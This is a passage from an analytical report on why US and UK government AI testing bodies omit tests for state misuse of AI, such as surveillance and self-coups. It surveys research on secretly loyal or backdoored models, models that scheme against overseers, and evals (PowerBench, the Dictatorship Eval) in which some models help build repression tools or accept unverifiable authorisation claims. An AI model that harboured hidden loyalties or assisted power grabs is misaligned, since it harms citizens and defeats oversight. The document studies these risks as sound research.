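The White House has also become more involved in running CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that by October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials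 told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the office more prominence and money. Neither side was discussing coups, but the move also matters for tests of government misuse. A self-coup test examines what a president might do, so a tester who wanted to run one would now have to make an awkward request to the president's own advisers, who could still approve it.

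AISI's reported personal ties to intelligence agencies are closer than CAISI's. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Its staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI.

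The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a financial conflict of interest as an early investor in Anthropic, but he sold his stake after joining. The institute's intelligence ties are harder to remove, but they are also useful. People from GCHQ know how interception works and which requests the law forbids, so they could probably write a better test of unlawful surveillance than almost anyone else.

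### Access to models

Governments have less control over access to models, because they mostly depend on developers' consent. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI could test it because Anthropic agreed.

AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained and built. They hardly need this information to test whether a model will compile a list of protesters, since they only have to ask it. But the audit experiment in FAI's article suggests that lacking it makes a secret loyalty much harder to find.

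A government can cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center reports that the apparent reason was a loophole through which foreign adversaries could use the models to find software flaws. Read literally, such an order would also shut out British government testers and any foreign researcher at an American university, so it could unintentionally end another government's evaluation.

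A refusal of access is fairly easy to detect when a developer is involved, because the developer knows what the testers asked for and may disclose it. But when a model version is built only for government use, as Claude Gov is, the agency that bought it could refuse testers access and the public might never find out.

### The halt to publication

A refusal is easiest to see when it concerns publication, because outsiders notice when reports stop. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409.

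Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the direction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. The direction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

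On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). His press release had a stronger headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role in testing. The letter contains no mention of possible misuse of AI by the American government.

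In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November they still had not resumed.

A few officials can therefore silence a federal testing office for at least five months with one instruction, and a senator from the president's own party could not quickly reverse it. The episode does not show that anyone was trying to avoid evidence about surveillance, a self-coup or entrenchment, and no reporting so far makes that connection.

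The interest explanation fits the details poorly. The two evaluations Budd cited were of Chinese models, and a president has no obvious reason to hide unflattering reports about those. The explanation is also mainly about tests that nobody commissions, whereas the direction stopped reports. Rivalry inside the administration may have played a part. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

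Still, the halt would matter if CAISI did run such a test. For example, its staff might find that a popular model would sort protesters' messages for any user who claimed to work for the police. Officials working for the president would then decide whether to tell the public.

The halt on CAISI's own reports did not stop its partner Scale from publishing DualChem results on 28 October. The DualChem questions stay private so that developers cannot train models on them. A partner could report a test of government misuse in the same way, if the government agreed to the subject.

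### Why Britain could keep publishing

AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It has also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need. The British government let AISI publish cyber results on Mythos even though alarm over the model had reportedly contributed to the US government's silence.

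AISI can report how far a model got through an attack without printing the commands it used, so cyber risk alone does not require a testing office to stop publishing. The American concern may still be sincere. US officials may have had more sensitive results to protect, or may be more cautious.

In 2025 AISI also published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Ministers allowed the finding to be published, which is weak evidence against the strong version of the interest explanation in Britain. However, the study did not test whether a model would run a minister's propaganda campaign.

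AISI withholds some research from the public and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot see how it decides what to withhold. No statute protects its freedom to publish, so a British minister might be able to stop its reports much as American officials stopped CAISI's.

### Unpublished and classified

The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 was classified from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. According to Budd's letter, the NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

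The White House finalised a voluntary AI testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September. It planned to discuss the framework with industry representatives on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the White House did not tell the public even when companies would start using it.

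Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government responded in September with 132 pages, nearly all blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages show little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. She did not say that officials chose secrecy to enable such abuse, and the redactions do not show whether they did, because a grey box could cover a hacking threshold, a company's trade secret or an argument about which risks to leave out. El-Mallawany expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

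FAI has described official evaluations as classified. For the United States, this was an overstatement while CAISI was still publishing, but it became more accurate after June 2026. It was never a good description of Britain, where it applies at most to the work that AISI withholds.

In the United States, stopping a report's publication does not make it classified. If CAISI's internal tests are still unclassified, a congressional committee could ask for the results and discuss them at a public hearing, and a campaign group could sue for them with a better chance of success than Protect Democracy has had so far. An employee who described an unclassified result to a reporter might lose their job, but could go to prison for disclosing a classified one.

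## Other explanations for the missing tests

Testing mandates could leave out power concentration for at least six reasons other than government self-interest. The mandates may be too old to cover it, or the officials who wrote them may have copied the security agencies' priorities. The tests may be too hard to design. Testers may fear a political row, officials may think that courts and laws already deal with the problem, and AI companies may not allow the tests. Several of these could be true at once.

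### The mandates came before the threat

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, and the United States founded its own institute soon afterwards. Forethought's detailed account of AI-enabled coups came out only in April 2025. Civil servants hurrying to build a new kind of institute could hardly commission tests for a danger that nobody had yet described step by step. Even now, perhaps only a dozen people work on the subject full-time, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

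But the idea was older than the institutes. Six months before AISI opened, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities for testers to look for. One was "political strategy", the planning and social understanding needed to gain and use political influence. The paper also counted the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments as an extreme risk, alongside mass deaths and huge economic damage. Its co-authors included Jade Leung, later AISI's chief technology officer, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. By September, Bengio and Christiano were on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became AISI. So people close to the institute knew from the start that a model might help someone win political power, but they did not yet have a worked-out account of how a head of state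 might use one.

If timing is the explanation, it also has to account for later revisions that left the subject out. It is a fair explanation for AISI's research agenda. On 6 May 2025, only weeks after Forethought's report, techUK (2025), a British trade association, described the agenda as recently published. Timing is a weaker explanation for CAISI's founding statement that June, and it doesn't explain the omission from Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord, which came more than a year after the report. The EU's code named concentration of power by July 2025. Other lists of priorities have also changed quickly. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a document only a year old to take account of AI agents and growing misuse.

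The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its agenda to cover more risks but still left out power concentration. Its *Navigating the uncharted* introduces a team that studies AI's effects on society, starting with four subjects: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. None of these is a traditional security threat, except perhaps crime. The team chose risks from current or near-term systems that could do serious harm and that it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate". An honest official who had read Forethought's report in 2025 might well have decided that a self-coup failed both conditions, since Forethought said that the AI in its scenarios did not exist yet.

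That reasoning works for robot armies. It doesn't work for reading intercepted messages, which current models can already do.

### The priorities came from security agencies

The Taskforce published its first progress report in September 2023, after only 11 weeks of work. The report gave two examples of how better AI could increase risks, one in cybersecurity and one in biosecurity. The Taskforce's advisory board initially had seven members, none of them a constitutional lawyer or a historian of coups. Three were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, whom the Taskforce introduced as someone who had helped to counter "terrorists, cyber-criminals and malign foreign powers". The other four were Bengio, Christiano, a doctor and the prime minister's representative for a forthcoming AI summit.

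The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* came out seven weeks later. Its sources included intelligence assessments, according to the government's press notice *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The section on misuse is about "bad actors" who carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation or design biological and chemical weapons. The paper describes political strategy as a skill that an AI system might use after escaping human control, and surveillance and the erosion of democratic norms as possible results of a market with too few AI companies. The sections on risk therefore cover an AI system taking power and a company having too much of it, but not a government using AI against its own citizens.

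AISI's founding paper, which referred to "malicious actors", followed in November. In it the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This was one of the main reasons for having a state institute, and it favoured testing for weapons and hacking risks, where the state has secrets that universities lack. The emphasis lasted, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's first two years of testing as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety".

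The way officials count harm has a similar history. Shevlane and his co-authors suggested three criteria for an extreme risk: tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Deaths and dollars are easy to write into a law, and California's SB 53 uses both at much lower levels. Political disruption has no unit, so a drafter who needs a threshold will tend to leave disruption out, even with no wish to protect a minister.

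This explanation fits the published lists better than any of the others because it predicts both what they include and what they leave out. However, it does not easily explain why they leave out coups by outsiders. Under the Security Service Act 1989, the functions of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, include protecting the country against actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. A list copied faithfully from MI5's legal duties would therefore have included a coup by a general or a company's chief executive. The published lists seem to have been copied from the agencies' everyday work, which in recent decades has mostly concerned terrorists, spies and hackers.

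The choice of tests also depends on whom ministers consulted. Ministers who invited security officials but no constitutional lawyer may simply have been thinking of the most urgent dangers. But an agency that serves the sitting government is unlikely to name that government as a possible threat, so a list of risks inherited from security agencies can still reflect the interests of the people in office.

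### The tests are hard to design

Testers can measure whether a model helps people make a pathogen by running an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with similar people who do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), based on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, describes the method. In a pathogen study, the comparison group might be students with an internet connection. Testers cannot run such a study for self-coups, because the user would be a president with an army and several ministries, and they cannot recruit a group of presidents and withhold the model from half of them.

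The skills needed for a self-coup are also too ordinary to stand out. Shevlane's team deliberately left general abilities, such as understanding text, off their list of dangerous capabilities, though they thought these could be relevant. This was sensible, because including them would have classified every useful model as dangerous. For political strategy, they suggested that a model might show its skill by scoring well in forecasting competitions on world affairs, but that is a very different task from planning a blockade of parliament.

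Researchers have also not agreed on what the tests should look for, which a tester has to decide before writing any questions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions. AI must help a small group acquire power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Yoon's martial law would not have counted, because it ended in six hours. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts "power centralization" in the same category as the unfair distribution of benefits, so a monopoly that made its shareholders rich could qualify. The *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about a guide to the subject, notes that some researchers worry most about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

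#### Sorting a million messages

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model can search a million private messages for signs of dissent. Using real messages would itself be an abuse, so the tester uses a million invented ones. In 5,000 of them, the sender criticises the government or plans to join a protest. The figures that follow are also invented.

The model finds 4,500 of the 5,000 messages that contain dissent. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, which is 9,950 messages. In total it flags 14,450 messages, of which about 31% contain dissent.

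For a baseline, the tester runs a keyword search on the same messages. It finds 2,500 of the 5,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 52,250 messages in total. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to read a message, reading the whole million would take four years. Checking the keyword results takes about 435 hours, or 11 working weeks. Checking the model's results takes about 120 hours, or three weeks, and turns up nearly twice as many dissenters.

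The tester can then study the model's willingness to help by repeating the task while changing who is asking and why. In one version the user is a polling company, in another a city council that wants to know what residents complain about, and in a third a police officer who was refused a warrant. The tester can easily count how often the model refuses each version.

| Question | What the tester can measure | What depends on the user |
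|---|---|---|
| How much dissent does the model find? | 4,500 of the 5,000 planted messages | Whether a complaint about hospital queues counts as dissent |
| How often is it wrong? | 9,950 false alarms | Whether anyone minds accusing innocent people |
| How much work does it save? | Three weeks of reading instead of 11 | Whether the clerks it replaces would have objected |
| Will it refuse? | The refusal rate for each stated purpose | Whether the user tells the truth about the purpose |
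| How much harm follows? | Nothing | Who receives the list, and who can stop them |

The row on false alarms shows why a threshold is so hard to set. A court would throw out a list that was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, but a secret police force willing to question 9,950 innocent people would find it very useful, and the mistakes might even help by frightening everyone else. A less accurate model is therefore not always safer, and no score marks the point at which message sorting becomes a threat to democracy.

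Testing a model cannot fill in the last row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that the effects of concentrated power depend on accountability and institutional constraints, even when the technology does exactly what its operators intend. A health department might use the sorted messages to find out why people distrust a vaccine, while the interior ministry might use them to draw up an arrest list.

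#### What researchers have managed to test

A small group with a modest sponsor ran such a test despite these difficulties. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) put 576 requests for help with shifting power to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. Language models did most of the drafting. Most of the researchers are in Buenos Aires, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, paid for the work. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested this before.

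The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which somebody else would lose power and the user would gain none, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. The last rate rose from 13.8% when one person would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would. There was weak evidence that models were more reluctant to help users who were already powerful. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from about 1% to 35%.

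PowerBench also leaves much untested. Its requests specified no method and involved nothing illegal or harmful, so the team never had to decide whether a particular step was legitimate. It measured whether models were willing to help, but not how good their help was. The models also refused 20.3% of a comparison set of requests that shifted no power but were awkward in other ways, such as dark fiction. Part of what looks like resistance to power grabs is probably general caution, although refusals in the comparison set did not rise with the size of the group affected.

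Measurement problems have not stopped governments from studying other difficult subjects. The AI Security Institute wanted to know whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help, which was as hypothetical as an AI-assisted self-coup. Its researchers broke the problem into smaller abilities, built simulated websites and networks, and produced 50 tasks. Researchers could break down a self-coup in the same way, with separate tasks for locating legislators, drafting an emergency decree and keeping a ministry's payroll running after half the clerks walk out.

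Even the established tests are less reliable than they look. The Singapore researchers wrote in 2025 that the science of evaluating models' capabilities and tendencies was still young, and that tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. Governments still tested whether models could help people make biological weapons. The lack of good measures explains why no law contains a threshold for power concentration, but it is a much less convincing reason for not running an exploratory test.

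A shortage of methods is also the easiest excuse for a reluctant government. Methods cost money to develop. Britain invested an initial £100 million in the Taskforce and planned to keep funding the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it needed the money. By 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. A small fraction of that effort would probably have produced a decent message-sorting test by now. An official who says in 2026 that nobody knows how to test for power concentration may be right, but that is partly because of what governments chose to fund in 2023.

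### Testers would have to judge their own government

Whoever writes a test of refusals has to decide which requests a model should refuse. In August 2019, during the argument over Brexit, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. The High Court in London held that this was not a matter for judges, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the suspension was unlawful. If a civil servant writing a test that summer had included a request for help drafting the prime minister's advice, they would have had to mark it as acceptable or unacceptable, and either mark would have put the testing institute on one side of a bitter national dispute.

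Many steps towards entrenchment, such as lowering the retirement age of judges, would put a tester in the same position. A tester who decides that a model should not help with such a step has taken sides on a bill that may be before Parliament, and one who decides that it should help may look foolish a few years later. It is easier to work on nerve agents, because no party supports them.

Both governments moved their institutes away from politically contentious subjects when they renamed them in 2025. Academics are wary of these subjects too. Martorell and colleagues found that models were slightly less likely to help American users take power from people in other countries than to help users in other countries take power from Americans. They declined to say whether this or any other bias was undesirable. A university team can decline to judge, but an American government office that published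 the same finding would immediately face questions about whether the models it favours are biased against Americans.

This explanation falls short because many forms of power concentration are uncontroversially wrong. No mainstream party defends reading a judge's private messages after a court has refused permission, and criminal law settles whether a model should help, as it does in AISI's tests of help with other crimes. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests starting with a minimal set of constraints that the public broadly supports, such as a rule that models must not assist a coup against a civilian government. Forethought admits that the line is hard to draw without making models refuse too much. A cautious tester could still start with the flagrant cases and leave contested ones, such as changes to judges' retirement age, for later.

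Testers are also willing to make political judgements about other countries. When CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, someone had to decide which narratives were misleading. So testers seem to avoid judging their own employers rather than politics in general. This brings the fear of a political row very close to the interest explanation, but the two differ in whose interest is at stake. An official may drop a test to protect their own career, even if the minister has never thought about AI surveillance and would have approved the test if asked.

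### Courts and laws already restrain the state

Governments may see an AI model as another piece of equipment, and rely on rules about its use instead of testing whether it would assist in abuses. Police forces, similarly, guard against unlawful arrests by training officers and requiring warrants, with courts punishing abuses, rather than by testing their vans. On this view, a rule about who may read a citizen's messages protects the citizen whether the reader is a clerk or a machine. Constitutions, privacy laws and rules on use, such as those that accompanied Biden's NSM-25, already provide such safeguards.

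The founding texts support this reading. The British government told AISI to work with existing organisations to avoid duplication, and to concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. Shevlane's group made a related choice on scientific grounds. They set aside "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on social, political and economic forces, because model tests reveal less about them. An official could reasonably conclude that the message-sorting example belongs to a privacy regulator.

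As stated, though, this argument would also rule out most of the institutes' work. Courts already punish fraud, hacking and poisoning, yet AISI tests whether models will help with many kinds of crime. One could reply that officials, unlike criminals, mostly obey the law. That reply works for everyday surveillance, where a minister who breaks the rules may end up in court, but it fails for a self-coup, in which the minister is trying to remove the courts that would enforce the law.

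Forethought argues that the existing checks on government use of AI are weak. Contracts often bar the company from keeping data, and legislatures often lack access and expertise. A warrant system also depends on the agency asking for a warrant. If an official doesn't ask, a judge who would have refused the warrant never learns how the model behaves for that official.

A division of labour can leave a gap if testers leave the government's conduct to lawyers while lawyers leave the behaviour of models to testers. Each may sincerely believe that the other is handling the problem, which would make this an ordinary bureaucratic gap. It is harder to call the gap an accident when the executive that would be restrained also writes the rules, assigns the testing, and leaves this one subject to the rules alone.

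### Developers might refuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models, and it describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs". In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. A tester in this position has good reason to limit its tests to dangers that also worry the developer.

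Testers may have avoided power concentration because it is awkward to raise with a developer. Testing whether a model would help a minister spy on judges could embarrass a government that is one of the developer's biggest customers, and testing whether the model is secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive amounts to accusing the company that gave the testers access.

The Singapore document highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety research that rival companies and countries would gain from sharing, on the grounds that nobody benefits when AI causes accidents or helps malicious users. That is broadly true of a pandemic, but a few people benefit a great deal from a self-coup. So when governments and companies set priorities together, they will tend to favour dangers that all of them fear.

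Dependence on developers also helps explain the lack of tests for a model's secret loyalty to the company that made it, which the interest explanation could not explain. A thorough search for such loyalty needs the model's weights and training data, and the developer under suspicion would have to hand them over.

Dependence explains very little about why tests of message sorting are missing, except for models built for government, such as Claude Gov. Anybody with a paid account can ask a commercial model to sort invented messages, and the PowerBench team collected almost half a million answers that way from 24 models. Developers would also find it hard to object in public. Anthropic, for example, states in its published principles for Claude that the model should not help concentrate power illegitimately, so a test would only check whether the company had done what it said. Nobody has reported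 a developer refusing such a test, perhaps because no government has proposed one.

### When the explanations overlap

The formula for the value of a test, d(p·H − s·B) − c, helps distinguish these explanations. If tests are hard to design, the cost c is high, and the chance d that a test leads to a working safeguard is low. Officials who wrote their mandates too early, or who copied a list of hostile outsiders, would underestimate p·H, the expected harm from other people. Courts and privacy laws reduce what a new safeguard could add, which lowers d or p·H. An uncooperative developer raises c and lowers d. Political exposure adds a burden on the tester. Only the interest explanation depends on s·B, the gain the commissioner would expect to lose.

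The explanations are separate in theory, but one term can change another over time. The cost of a test falls as people work on methods, and a government with a lot to lose from a safeguard will not pay for that work. Suppose such a government loses an election after eight years in office. Its successor has no plans to spy on anybody, but no methods exist and a test would cost as much as ever. In the earlier example, the well-meaning government would run the surveillance test only if c fell from 1 to below 0.3. The successor therefore skips the test because of its cost, which stayed high because its predecessor acted out of self-interest.

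A government may at first neglect a subject because of bad timing or priorities taken from others, as Britain seems to have done in 2023. It may later gain a reason to keep neglecting it, once its agencies depend on a tool that a test might restrict. Its mandate would be worded the same throughout, so the wording would not reveal the change in motive.

Evidence that self-interest played some part in a missing test therefore doesn't show that it was the main cause, and it may have played a part even when officials sincerely gave a technical reason. Judging this requires knowing who made each decision and what they could have known at the time. The cost of testing, at least, should soon fall. Martorell's team plan to release their requests and code, so a government that wants to measure how readily models help with power grabs will be able to start from an existing test.

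## Comparing the explanations against the evidence

If governments avoid testing for their own possible misuse of AI because they might gain from that misuse, organisations without an army or a police force, such as universities, should be more willing to run those tests. But if the tests are missing because they are hard to design, or because hardly anyone had thought of them before 2025, universities and companies should mostly lack them too.

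The explanations also predict different political tests. A self-interested government would be willing to check whether a model repeats Chinese propaganda, since that test poses no risk to its own leaders. Officials who fear political controversy would avoid tests on domestic politics altogether.

| Explanation | Companies, evaluators and universities | Official tests that suspect someone else | Official tests of political persuasion |
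|---|---|---|---|
| Government interest | Test more than governments do | Yes | Possible, but with private results |
| Mandates came too early | Few tests before 2025, more since | No prediction | Yes, because the worry is older |
| Priorities came from security agencies | Same omission, if they use the same lists | Yes, if the suspect is foreign | Yes, as foreign interference |
| Tests are hard to design | Few tests, and poor ones | Where measurement is easy | Yes, because a survey can measure it |
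| Fear of a political row | Universities test freely | Foreign suspects only | No |
| Courts and laws are enough | Little reason to test | Yes, if domestic law can't reach the suspect | Yes, because most persuasion is legal |
| Developers might refuse | Outsiders test only models on public release | Yes, for models anyone can download | Yes, for models on public release |

Several explanations share a prediction in at least one column, so no single case can rule out much.

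### Company safety frameworks

Each of the big AI developers publishes a safety framework, which lists the dangers it tests new models for and the precautions it will take if a test goes badly. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and reports its test results in a "system card" for each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

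Two items in that card come close to power concentration. The first, research so fast that it disrupts the global balance of power, concerns rivalry between states. The second is a misaligned model that harms a major government by undermining decisions inside it. In a self-coup, by contrast, the head of government is responsible for the harm, and the model may be working exactly as its developer intended.

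The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in that version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to a list that already included weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Neither list includes coups, self-coups or entrenchment.

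None of the three companies commands soldiers, yet their lists look much like AISI's. Government interest therefore cannot fully explain the omission unless the companies took their lists from governments, and they did so only in part. The risks that officials name do affect what Anthropic tests, since it now keeps a separate compliance framework to show that it meets California's law and the EU Code. But Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks in 2023, before either text existed.

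Companies may also have reasons to stay silent, because their leaders could be perpetrators too. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists AI company executives among the people a model might secretly serve. It cites a model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A chief executive who controls what the company tests has the same conflict of interest as a president who controls what CAISI tests.

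A defender of the interest explanation can therefore say that companies and governments both avoid testing for their own misconduct. This claim is plausible but broader than the original one. It also doesn't explain why companies leave out misuse by heads of state, since a chief executive would lose nothing by listing it, except perhaps some government business.

### Independent evaluators

Outside evaluators are a better comparison with governments than companies are, because they have neither an army nor an AI model of their own. The best known are METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete alone, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. METR's testing of Anthropic's September 2026 models concerned the automation of AI research.

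Neither group's best-known tests check whether a model would help a person seize power. Apollo's researchers did at least warn, in a 2025 paper on AI that companies use internally, that a company could gain power unnoticed and threaten democratic institutions. But Apollo's best-known tests look for models that scheme on their own behalf.

This is stronger evidence against the interest explanation than the companies' silence is. The most likely reason is specialisation, since both groups grew out of worries about AI escaping human control. Like AISI, they depend on developers for early access to models.

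*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes a similar omission. It describes four kinds of attacker (nation-states that want to undermine the United States, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists) but does not include the US government. The insiders include company executives, who Banerjee and Aarne think may face "unprecedented temptation" if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. FAI later used the paper in its argument about the executive branch.

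Banerjee and Aarne did notice the problem. In a passage on political bias, they call for independent oversight to keep the models that agencies buy free from foreign influence and "domestic capture". But their four recommendations all give the work to the federal government. Intelligence agencies would run exercises in breaking into AI companies' systems, and the results would be classified. NIST would write security standards, the Department of Homeland Security would share warnings about threats, and defence and intelligence research agencies would fund better detection.

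IAPS has no police force and nothing to gain from an AI secretly loyal to a president. But it was advising federal officials, and an adviser who wants an agency to adopt a proposal has an obvious reason not to list that agency's leaders as suspects. Government interest could affect independent work in this way without any official intervening. Nothing in the report shows that this happened, and the report may have focused on foreign sabotage because that subject is large enough on its own.

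### What Anthropic forbids and what it tests

Anthropic's framework leaves out power grabs, but its instructions to its own model cover them. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it trains the model to hold. The constitution says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request "comes from Anthropic itself", and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether the power is gained through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and a free press can still check it, and whether the user is acting openly.

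A tester could turn those criteria into pairs of requests. In one request, a president asks for help drafting a decree that parliament will debate. In the other, the president asks for the same decree but wants it kept secret from parliament until troops have closed the building. Martorell and colleagues also note OpenAI's position that models should not erode participation in civic life.

For a while, Anthropic had a rule against power grabs but no well-known test of whether Claude followed it. Biden's framework for national security agencies had the same gap. Anthropic had no electoral reason for its gap, but a rule takes less work to write than a test.

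An outsider, the Stanford political scientist Hall, built the test. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes 138 scenarios that draw on the methods of historical authoritarians. In some, the user works for a government and wants a mass surveillance system or a reform that quietly ends judicial independence. In others, the user works for an AI company and wants to hide safety problems from inspectors or use customers' data to find the company's critics. In March 2026, Hall tested five models on the scenarios at six levels of difficulty, from plain requests to harmless-looking code changes.

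Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, Hall asked the models to fix or extend software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five nearly always complied. GPT-5.4 repaired the database of a social credit system without questioning what it was for, but Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for identifying dissidents and disrupting their activities.

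The coding result probably matters more for a real self-coup, because a government that wants to track its opponents will have contractors open a code file and ask an AI model for a faster search. It is unlikely to ask a chatbot for a repression system.

Anthropic adopted the test within about two months. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, the Opus 4.8 system card includes it under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and the new model improved on its predecessors. So one company tests its models' propensity to help with repression and entrenchment, even though its catastrophic-risk framework does not require it to. Hall said OpenAI, Google and the rest still needed to follow.

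Hall also reported that Anthropic was using the scenarios in training. That may make Claude safer, but it makes the score less informative, because a model can learn to recognise published scenarios. Hall wants future scenarios to stay secret. The eval had covered 20 models by the time of a later run. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

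Anthropic also tests a capability that would help a party trying to stay in office. In an evaluation introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model runs an influence campaign on a simulated social network while moderators and opponents work against it. The summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes one scenario in which the campaign uses fake grassroots accounts to suppress voting. Anthropic runs the test on a version of the model with reduced safety training, so the score reflects the model's capability rather than how often it refuses.

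Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that such a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being persuaded were simulated. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. An official who falsely says that a judge has approved a search would exploit this weakness, although Anthropic was not testing for self-coups when it measured it.

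*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military. The soldier comparison therefore applies only to the public version of Claude. Dependence on a government customer explains this large exception better than a shortage of methods, because Anthropic already has the rule and the test.

### Suspects other than the home government

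American officials do test models for political behaviour when they suspect someone other than their own government. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The State Department has a benchmark for the same purpose, CCP-Narrative-Bench, which Banerjee and Aarne consider a reliable way to detect systematic bias.

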